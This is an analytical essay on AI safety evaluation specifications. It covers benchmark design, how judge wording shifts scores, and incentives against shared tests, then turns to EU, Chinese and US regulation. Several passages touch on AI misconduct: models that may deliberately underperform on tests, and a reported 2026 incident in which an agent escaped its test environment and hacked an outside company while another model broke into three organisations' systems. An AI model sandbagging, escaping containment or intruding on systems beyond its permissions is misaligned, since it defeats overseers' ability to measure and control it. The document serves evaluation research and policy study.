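# What pushes AI developers toward shared, formal evaluation specifications

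## What an evaluation specification contains and why developers do not share one

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers run evaluations to compare models, catch faults, and decide whether a model is fit for release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety plans that depend on evaluations. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind these plans. The developer works out how a system could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for that harm, tries to get the model to perform them, and holds back release or further training if the model can.

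A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 400 harmful requests and a program that counts how many the model goes along with. An evaluation specification is the full statement of a test, and a benchmark supplies only part of it. People use these terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of ten governments and the bodies they run, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and notes in a footnote that many people call that a benchmark. Methods vary even more than terms. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Developers mostly devise their own specifications and leave parts of them unwritten.

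### The parts of a specification

A specification starts with a claim, the sentence about the system that a good result would support. "The chatbot refuses requests for help with serious crimes" and "no user can talk the chatbot into helping with serious crimes" sound alike but need very different tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 came with a statement of the risks they leave out. A specification also needs more than a one-word label for the harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared how five benchmarks, whose designers had all started from the usage policies of large AI providers, ranked 13 open models. The rankings mostly agreed on fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the average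 was only 0.29 on privacy, so "privacy" evidently meant something different in each benchmark.

The system under test includes the model and its version, the company serving it, the safeguards in force, and any scaffold, meaning the software that wraps a model and decides what text reaches it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, without a scaffold and inside each of three, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options and most of the calls therefore received a different question. The pooled score also masked large differences between models. On questions that test whether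 a model flatters its user, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

A specification also defines the task distribution, the population of requests from which the test items come. Of the five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison, HarmEval uses prompts selected with a program that detects toxic language, while StrongREJECT uses prompts selected for having specific, checkable answers. Scorers disagreed nearly twice as much about answers to the HarmEval prompts as about answers to the StrongREJECT prompts. The task distribution also includes the format of the questions. Gringras found that turning a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one changed measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points on three of the five sets of questions tested, though the two formats also used different scoring methods.

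Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. It matters most when a developer claims that a model can't do something, because a model that fails a task after one careless prompt may succeed after a better one. The International Network advises evaluators to split the test items into a handful for exploration, a large set for tuning prompts and a separate set for the final score. It calls tuning on the final set "one of the most common and consequential" mistakes. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when the threat is misuse by people, evaluators can give themselves more access than any attacker will have. When the threat is a system that might cause harm on its own or deliberately underperform, they see no current way to justify assuming that testers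 have reached the limit of its abilities.

An evaluation specification includes a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what it knows, what it can access and how many attempts it has. Without a threat model, an attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts that a judge scores as successful) has no fixed meaning.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success or failure. For safety tests it is usually another language model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of chatbot behaviour, found that judges agreed closely on how often models refuse harmless requests (correlation 0.990) but much less on how often they help with harmful ones (0.356). Khan and Hadfield-Menell list what a developer would have to publish to specify a judge fully: the judge model and its version, inference settings, scoring prompt, rubric,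 scale, threshold, policy text, examples, evidence of calibration, and the rule for combining scores.

The statistical part of a specification covers the number of items, the number of tries at each, how the results are combined, and the margin of error. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer one time in ten, a tester who tries each request once reports a failure rate of 10%, while a tester who tries each request ten times and counts it as a failure if any answer is harmful reports about 65%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review, 166 rely mainly or wholly on simple pass/fail proportions, typically with no confidence interval.

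Last comes the decision rule: which result counts as passing, and what the developer does if the system fails.

### Two laboratories, one chatbot

A small difference between evaluations can change the result, as in this example of two imaginary laboratories testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The scores below are real and come from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), but the 20% pass mark is invented.

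| Part | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot refuses requests for harmful help | Same |
| System under test | DeepSeek V3, one answer per request, randomness off | Same |
| Tasks | 400 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark | Same |
| Elicitation | None beyond the request itself | Same |
| Threat model | A user who asks once and uses no tricks | Same |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6, introduced as an "expert in AI safety assessment" | Claude Sonnet 4.6, introduced as a "seasoned content safety specialist" |
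| Statistics | Share of answers the judge calls harmful | Same |
| Decision rule | Pass if under 20% | Same |
| Result | 13.3%, pass | 33.3%, fail |

Both judges read the same stored answers, with the same definition of harm (specific, actionable information that enables the harmful act) and the same instruction to go through an answer claim by claim. Only the phrasing of the instructions differed. A margin of error would not have revealed the effect of phrasing, because it covers only chance variation in which requests were sampled, not variation due to the judge. With 400 requests, the usual 95% intervals run from about 10% to 17% and from about 29% to 38%, and they don't overlap.

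Across all twelve wordings that Zhang tried, the score for this model ran from 13.3% to 37.5%. GPT-4.1's score moved by only 2.1 points, so the wider range is not a general margin of error. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, a quarter of the test, where the score swung by 39.6 points between wordings. The swing was 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and zero for harassment. A laboratory that took the word "dangerous" seriously would have left out the copyright requests, which would have removed much of the disagreement. Because the claim was vague, the test included an ambiguous set of tasks, and the judge's scores on them depended on the wording. Zhang had no human labels for checking which wording was right, and concludes that such benchmarks are "under-specified" rather than inaccurate.

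Laboratories can also choose judges with different standards, which changes scores more than rewording does. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected their 13 models' answers to the prompts of a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions and ran five scorers on the same answers. The benchmark's own scorer, which counts nearly any answer as a failure, marked 97% unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45%, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29%, and JailbreakBench's, which looks for specific harmful detail, 12%.

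Changing the judge affects rankings less than scores, at least for the models at the top and bottom. In both studies, the safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every judge. Models in the middle changed rank, and one finance model held nine of the 13 positions under different judges. A buyer can probably avoid a terrible model without a shared specification, but a buyer or regulator choosing between two decent models needs one.

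### Four degrees of formality

People can write a specification more or less precisely, and the precision decides what an outsider can check.

The loosest form of specification is a prose checklist, such as the International Network's guide, which lists details for evaluators to document, such as sampling settings, reasoning effort, the company serving the model, and whether safeguards were on. A reader can check that a developer addressed each topic. But Laboratories A and B would both tick the box for "judge with a detailed rubric", and the reader would learn nothing about the twenty-point gap.

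A machine-readable record puts the same information into fields with fixed names. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a recent design that links such records of individual test runs to descriptions of the benchmarks used. A program can compare two records and report that their scoring prompts differ, but it can't determine whether either record is true.

The specification of an executable test is its code. In Inspect, the testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an evaluation combines a dataset, a "solver" that produces an answer to each item, and a scorer that marks it. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. The score may still vary a little, because outputs differ even with randomness turned off. Different companies can also serve the same model with materially different abilities. The code also doesn't show whether the test supports the claim based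 on it.

The strictest form is a language with defined semantics, in which every expression has a fixed mathematical meaning. The usual choice for AI agents (models that act through tools such as databases and browsers) is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A rule for an airline's booking agent might read

G (cancel → ¬flown)

where G means "at every step", the arrow means "only if", and ¬ means "not". At every step, the agent cancels a ticket only if the passenger has not flown any part of it. Given a log of the agent's actions, a program can decide whether the rule held, with no judge and no opinion. RAS-Eval, from *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents* (2025), tests agents with rules of this kind. A formal language also lets people reason about the specification itself, for instance to prove that two rules can never both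 hold.

Code can check terms like "cancel" and "flown" because they are entries in a database, but nobody has a formula for "dangerous answer". The chatbot test above can therefore become executable code, but a judge still has to decide whether an answer is dangerous. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem with the written principles, or constitutions, that some developers train models on. These principles have no formal semantics, two of them may conflict, and there is no way to prove that a model complies with any one of them. Language models can translate them into logic, but the survey finds that a gap in meaning remains between the original and the translation.

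### A review of 80 benchmarks

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents to find out what security or safety requirements their designers had set for the agent. The team began with a keyword search of a preprint server, covering January 2022 to March 2026, which returned 553 papers. Excluding robotics and reinforcement learning left 413. A language model read the titles and abstracts and discarded 112 that proposed no benchmark. As a check, one author labelled 100 of the papers by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The team then inspected the remaining 301 papers and kept 80.

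| Requirements set for the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| General goals with the key terms undefined | 19 |
| Verifiable rules that apply to every task | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

Sixty-one percent of the benchmarks set no requirements, and only seven set any that an outsider could verify. AgentHarm is typical of those that set none. An agent tested on it is supposed to refuse to help forge a passport, but is never told that safety outranks obedience. In the next group, a typical instruction tells the agent not to fulfil "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". Designers also disagree about what an agent should do. MobileSafetyBench requires it always to ask before sharing private information, while MPCI requires it to work out whether the social setting makes sharing suitable. The researchers tried to reconstruct the missing rules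 from test data, but gave up because the data was contradictory. One benchmark for sales software, for example, counts a question about a customer lead as a privacy violation and a near-identical question as legitimate.

Hong and colleagues' finding covers only requirements, which are one part of a specification. A benchmark with no stated requirements may still have scoring code that anyone can run, but outsiders lack the rule that the code implements. The classification also involved judgement, since verifiability comes in degrees, and the researchers favour hard-coded checks on what agents may do, a remedy that needs explicit rules.

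Their other results suggest that formal rules are realistic for agents with a narrow job. All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules concern such agents, which handle tasks like airline bookings or serve as a car's voice assistant. In the two that the team studied closely, ordinary program checks could enforce 59 of the 69 relevant requirements. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, whose possible harms are hardest to list, had rules of this kind.

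### Why each developer keeps its own test

Ignorance doesn't explain the gap very well. Checklists exist, and so does free test software. The incentives explain more.

Suppose developers A and B each choose between a shared specification and their own. Each developer that adopts the shared one gives outsiders a result they can check. Buyers and regulators then trust the whole industry a little more, which adds 3 points to each company's total. A company that keeps its own test gains 2 points, and one that switches loses 2. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell gives A's total first.

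| | B shares | B keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A keeps its own** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by keeping its own test than by switching to the shared specification, and the same is true for B. So both keep their own tests and get 2 points each, when they would have had 4 each if both had switched. In general, suppose each switch is worth v to each company, a private test is worth p to its owner, and a company loses c by switching. Then both companies will keep their own tests, even though they would be better off if both switched, whenever p + c is more than v and less than 2v.

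Developers benefit in several ways from keeping their evaluation specifications private. Where a law requires evaluation without saying what counts as valid evidence, Khan and Hadfield-Menell note, developers keep wide discretion over prompts, scorers, thresholds and what to report. A company that can choose between reporting 12% and 97% will be tempted to pick the figure that suits it. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, report a consensus among practitioners that evaluations are "the *real moat*" because rivals can copy models and prompts, while a good private test suite lets a team improve its product faster than they can. Sharing the suite would give up that advantage. A company that switches to a shared test also can't compare this year's model with last year's unless it runs the old test again.

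Developers also have legitimate reasons not to share a specification, since a hospital and a games company need to know different things. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build their own evaluations in place of "one-size-fits-all tests". The International Network wants scoring to stay the same across models but is less strict about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may badly understate another's abilities. If that is right, developers could share the claim, the judge and the decision rule while varying the elicitation.

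The table assumes that a lone adopter produces the full benefit of sharing, which is questionable because comparison requires at least two companies. If a lone adopter produces no benefit, a company gets −2 if it shares alone, 4 if both share, and 2 if it keeps its own test, whatever the other does. Two outcomes are then stable, both companies sharing and both keeping their own tests, because neither company gains by switching alone. Outside pressure would have to last only until both companies share, whereas under the table's original payoffs it would have to be permanent, because each company would return to its own test as soon as the pressure eased.

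### Three events that might break the deadlock

*To Be or to Game*, a 2026 blog post by a risk management specialist who has worked with the United Nations staff pension fund, argues that AI evaluation has no shared formal statement of what a test should certify. It expects developers to be pushed toward one, and argues that any one of three events would be enough to produce it.

In the first, a regulator demands formal specifications, which then become a legal document and stop being each laboratory's choice. The author thinks this the likeliest in the near term, on the ground that laboratories respond to regulation faster than to academic results. In the second, a laboratory finds a technique that works only when benchmarks share a specification language. The suggested candidates are automated red teaming (software that searches for ways to make a model misbehave) and checks across models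 for contamination, the presence of test items in training data. Competitors then adopt the language or fall behind. In the third, someone proves a soundness theorem of the form

Pr(adversary fools the evaluation) ≤ ε

under stated conditions, and every later paper has to match it or explain why it can't. The model here is cryptography, which by the author's account had plenty of techniques in the early 1980s and became a field with theorems around 1985, once it had definitions of soundness.

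The post credits this diagnosis to an earlier piece, *We need a Science of Evals*, by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The piece describes a field maturing from exploration, through informal agreement on good practice, to formal standards with statistical confidence estimates, at which point it is "ready for law". Aviation took from the start of the twentieth century to about 1960 to go through these stages. Apollo called for research and coordination but did not say what would trigger this progression. Some readers doubted that one science could cover so much. One commenter proposed separating tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do, and thought the second group was too broad for any common method.

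The three-event argument is a bold hypothesis. An earlier post by the same author, *Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3*, says that any of the three "would probably suffice"; the later version drops the "probably" without adding evidence. The present state is an ordinary equilibrium in both versions of the payoff table, which is why it lasts, although the author calls it a "stable disequilibrium". The three events would also affect the payoffs differently: a regulator would add to the disadvantages of keeping a test private, while a new technique would make a shared specification more valuable. A theorem would do neither directly, unless buyers or regulators started asking for the guarantee.

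Another problem is that "shared" and "formal" are separate properties. A regulator could require every developer to use the same prose checklist, which would be shared but barely formal. If a mathematician proved a bound for one laboratory's private test, the result would be formal, but no other developer would share it. The author partly accepts this, conceding that a bound proved for text models would reveal little about models that handle images or take actions.

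The argument at least has testable predictions. If a law already requires developers to evaluate their models and each still writes its own protocol, then a legal requirement in that form is not enough to produce a shared specification, and its wording and enforcement need a closer look. If laboratories use automated red teaming heavily without agreeing on a threat model, then either the technique works without a common language or its users are putting up with results they cannot compare. And if bounds of the form ≤ ε already exist for some tests but most developers ignore them, then the obstacle is either the conditions attached to the theorems or that nobody insists on the bounds.

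## How European law turns a duty to evaluate into pressure for common methods

The European Union's AI Act has required AI evaluations since August 2025, which makes the EU the best place to check whether a regulator's demand produces a shared specification. The duty falls on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

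Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, these companies must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article names no protocol, tool or benchmark and refers to no list of them. It sets the purpose of the tests, which is to find and reduce systemic risks, but not the tasks, judge, statistics or decision rule. The Act doesn't define "standardised". The word seems to call for a common method, but a company could argue that a protocol qualifies if the company applies it in the same way to all its own models.

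*Article 53* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, empowers the Commission to set "measurement and calculation methodologies" for the computing resources and energy that a model uses, so that companies' documentation is comparable and verifiable. The Commission has no equivalent power for evaluation results, but it can amend the annex that lists what a company's technical documentation must contain, so it could at least demand more detail about tests.

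### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. The experts assumed that the duties in this part would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

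Measure 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of each systemic risk, including some open-ended testing for surprises. It lists example methods, such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, without recommending one over another. Appendix 3 sets three criteria for rigour. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test, external validity means it holds outside the test, and reproducibility means others can obtain the same result. The glossary suggests ways to show each, such as large samples, repeated runs and keeping test data out of training, but a company can choose among them.

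The rules on elicitation are more specific. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model in the risk scenario under study. They must also give the model tools and scaffolds that at least match those it is likely to have in use. This rules out testing a model with a single careless prompt. But the company writes the risk scenario, so it also decides how skilled the assumed attacker is.

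Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Under Measure 7.3, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before releasing a model. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explains how the signatory ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model's abilities. The table sorts the main duties by whether they constrain the test itself or only what the company discloses about it.

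| Duty | Constrains | What the company still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Include open-ended testing (Measure 3.2) | Method | Which tests to run |
| Match likely attackers and users in elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Method | Who the likely attackers are |
| Test safeguards under attack (Appendix 3.3) | Method | The attacks and the number of attempts |
| Give testers adequate access, time and computing power (Appendix 3.4) | Method | How much is adequate, though 20 business days is the Code's example for most tests |
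| Use outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | Method | Which qualified evaluators |
| Report results, scoring and elicitation (Measure 7.3) | Disclosure | The scoring and elicitation themselves |
| Supply at least five random samples per relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3) | Disclosure | The tasks that the samples come from |
| Record the reasons for choosing a method (Measure 10.1) | Disclosure | The method |

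Even the duties about method concern who does the testing and how hard they try, and don't fix a task, a judge or a pass mark. For the decision rule, Measure 4.1 has each company define its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The Code does give every signatory the same four subjects to test: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But naming the same subject only weakly constrains how companies test it, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results on privacy showed.

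The five random samples are of limited help. Suppose Laboratories A and B from the earlier example, whose judges rated 13.3% and 33.3% of the same answers harmful, each reported to the AI Office. Their judges must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the answers. If they disagreed on exactly a fifth, an official who read five random answers would have about a 33% chance of seeing none of the disputed ones, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. With 20 answers, the chance falls to about 1%. Rare failures are much harder to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 tries, five samples will include one only about 5% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, and probably should routinely.

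The reports also go only to the Office. Companies publish at most a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed, so the Office can compare two companies' scoring methods but buyers and rivals can't. This restriction protects the private advantage that developers get from their own tests and probably makes them more willing to disclose, but it also means that disclosure does little to help outsiders compare models.

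### What a signature is worth

Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that comply with a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under this presumption, authorities treat a company that follows the standard as having met the requirements it covers. Until such a standard is available, companies may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance". Article 53(4) makes the same distinction for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. Some accounts of the Act credit signatories of a code with the presumption, but the Act's wording doesn't support this.

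When a company is presumed to comply, the Commission has to show that it does not. A signatory to the Code offers its adherence as evidence, which the Commission may find insufficient. No company has the presumption for the duties in Article 55 today, because standards bodies have yet to publish a harmonised standard for them.

Amendments in 2026 slightly weakened the Code's status. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the Commission only assesses whether a code covers the legal duties and publishes its view. The amendments did not change another clause of Article 56, which lets the Commission write common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate. That clause is the Act's most direct way to prescribe a test, but the Commission cannot use it for now because it judged the Code adequate in August 2025.

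Companies still have good reasons to sign the Code. A company that stays out must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may get more requests for information. Even companies that reject the Code are therefore measured against it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went well beyond the Act. Signing did not commit any company to run the same tests as another signatory.

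### The Commission's own tests

Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to test models itself. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows this when the information a company has supplied is insufficient to assess its compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, and its remit includes evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

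The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how such a test works. The Commission first adopts a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access can equal or exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a company can't obstruct a test with a slow connection. It can also make the company stop logging what the testers do, which makes it much harder for the company to learn the test items and prepare its next model for them.

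The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. In judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as any contract with the company under test or another AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably sensible, because evaluators learn the job by working with developers, and a strict ban would exclude many of the most experienced ones. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if it seriously doubts the expert's independence.

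A reference method could emerge from repeated use, even though the regulation doesn't require the Commission to run a particular test, use the same one on every company or publish its method. If the Office ran one cyberattack test on models from three companies, a fourth would have an obvious reason to run a similar test before release, because a good score on its own test would help little if the model later did badly on the Office's. Companies would need to know roughly how the Office's test worked, though the test items could stay secret.

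It is less certain that the Office has enough staff to do this. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández put the number working on AI safety at 40 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit, out of a total of 200.

So far the Office has made more progress on common criteria for testers than on common tests. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes how, in July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, announces a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders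 work inside a company with access like an employee's. These workshops may give "state of the art" a practical meaning, as experts propose approaches, the Office consolidates them, and companies learn what it is likely to expect.

### Fines and the first cases

Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the law.

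The Commission first used its powers in August 2026, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, listed external evaluation among the subjects of the Commission's requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

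The most serious cases began with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both developers voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

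Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which suggests that the Act covers some conduct before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure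 to assess risk during internal research.

Even a fine in these cases might do little to promote common test methods. The main complaint would be that the companies failed to contain their models or foresee what they might do, and the Commission could establish that without deciding which benchmark or judge a company should have used. A decision could also take years, because the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

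### Whether "state of the art" brings developers together

The threat of a fine favours a shared test only if using that test makes a fine less likely. In the first section's payoff model, a company that switches alone gains v, loses its private advantage p and pays a switching cost c. Let F be the fine, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances of paying it with a private test and a shared one. The company's net gain from switching is then

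v − p − c + (q₁ − q₂)F

If the AI Office treats both tests alike, q₁ equals q₂ and the size of the fine doesn't affect the choice. With the earlier illustrative numbers (v = 3, p = 2, c = 2), a developer gains from switching only if the shared test reduces the expected fine by more than one point. A presumption of conformity could produce that difference, since it would make one method legally safer than the rest. The Code creates much less of a difference, because a private test and a shared one can both satisfy its general criteria.

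The Code's definitions are also in tension. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research that "goes beyond best practice". A company using state-of-the-art methods has therefore gone beyond those its competitors have agreed on. The Act requires protocols that are both standardised and state of the art, but a method usually has to stop changing for a while before people can standardise it.

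Signatories still face some pressure toward common practice. A signatory must be ready to justify its choice of methods, and must update its report on a model if a new evaluation method materially improves the state of the art. If one company starts testing its models with far better tools and finds abilities that everyone had missed, the AI Office can ask the others why they haven't done the same. This is a realistic way to spread good practices because the Office has only a handful of companies to supervise. It is more likely to spread practices such as stronger elicitation, outside testers and repeated runs than to produce a single set of tasks or threshold, because a company can defend a different benchmark more easily than a lack of effort.

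It is too early to tell whether the duty to evaluate will lead to common methods. Companies have had the duty since August 2025, and the law has not produced a common protocol. But the Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and outsiders can't see the full reports that would show whether companies' methods are becoming more alike. The blog post *To Be or to Game* predicted that a regulator would demand formal specifications. So far the EU has demanded only evaluations and prose descriptions of them, which is a much weaker requirement.

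Industry objects, with some reason, that stricter, more prescriptive rules would freeze immature methods. Gringras found that even the format of the questions can shift a safety score, so a regulator that had fixed the format early might have locked in a misleading test. Developers could also train their models to pass a test that stayed the same for years. The Code accepts part of the objection. Its preamble describes finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge" and welcomes alternatives that achieve equal or better safety.

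A vague rule is hard to enforce. To fine a company for a poor evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the evaluation fell short of the state of the art, and the company could bring in experts to argue otherwise. For example, a company could pick the most lenient of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's widely differing scorers and describe it accurately under Measure 7.3, and an official would struggle to prove that the choice broke Appendix 3.

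The objection is much stronger against fixed tasks than against fixed reporting. A rule that companies must hand over the judge's exact instructions, the number of test items and the margin of error would not go out of date as models improved, and it would give the Office something to check. For the parts that do change, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter proposed regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

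*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent body, housed within the institutions that the AI Act created, to develop evaluation standards and revise them as risks change. Developers would make commitments to support the body. The proposal sets four goals for an evaluation: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability, which is roughly how easily different organisations can run the same test. The Code uses the first three as its criteria for rigour but leaves out portability. Portability matters most for a shared specification, because a test can be rigorous and reproducible while depending on tools that only one company has.

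The EU already has some of the pieces of such a taskforce in the Scientific Panel and the AI Office's workshops, but neither is responsible for maintaining a common set of tests. A taskforce could do this faster than a standards body, but it would depend on cooperation from developers, who have reasons to keep their best tests private. Its methods would matter if the AI Office used them to judge what counts as state of the art. Under Article 55(2), however, a company that followed them would get the presumption of conformity only once they had become part of a harmonised standard, which usually takes years.

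## Prescribed pass marks in China, disclosure and voluntary testing in the United States

China has published a pass mark for AI models, a step the EU has so far avoided. Chinese companies that want to register a chatbot or image generator for public use follow a document that specifies how many questions to ask, how many answers to check and what share of those answers must be acceptable. In the United States, California and New York have instead passed laws requiring developers to publish descriptions of their own methods. The US federal government has built a test but keeps its contents secret.

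### China's question banks

Article 17 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, supplied the details in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes this document as a clear standard for the assessment. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

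Both texts list the same 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. To test for these risks, a company builds three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and checks the model's responses.

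| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank must include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age, occupation and health, so a model that refuses all questions on sensitive subjects should fail.

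People check one sample of answers from the main bank, and software checks another using keywords or a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories). At least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass. The texts define model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a company can't rely on a filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user. This definition partly specifies which system is being tested, a detail many safety benchmarks leave vague.

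### How the test connects to registration

Under the 2024 text, a company submits an assessment report when it registers a service. It can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the safety assessment and for the assessment's legal part. The company marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". A company that departs from a provision can explain how its own measure achieves the same effect.

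The numbers are less binding than they look. TC260 used "shall" for the pass marks but "should" for the sizes of the question banks, which under its own rules makes the sizes recommendations that don't affect the overall result. In GB/T 45654, only the 90% pass mark is in the main body. The question banks, samples and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the "T" in the standard's number means the whole document is recommended.

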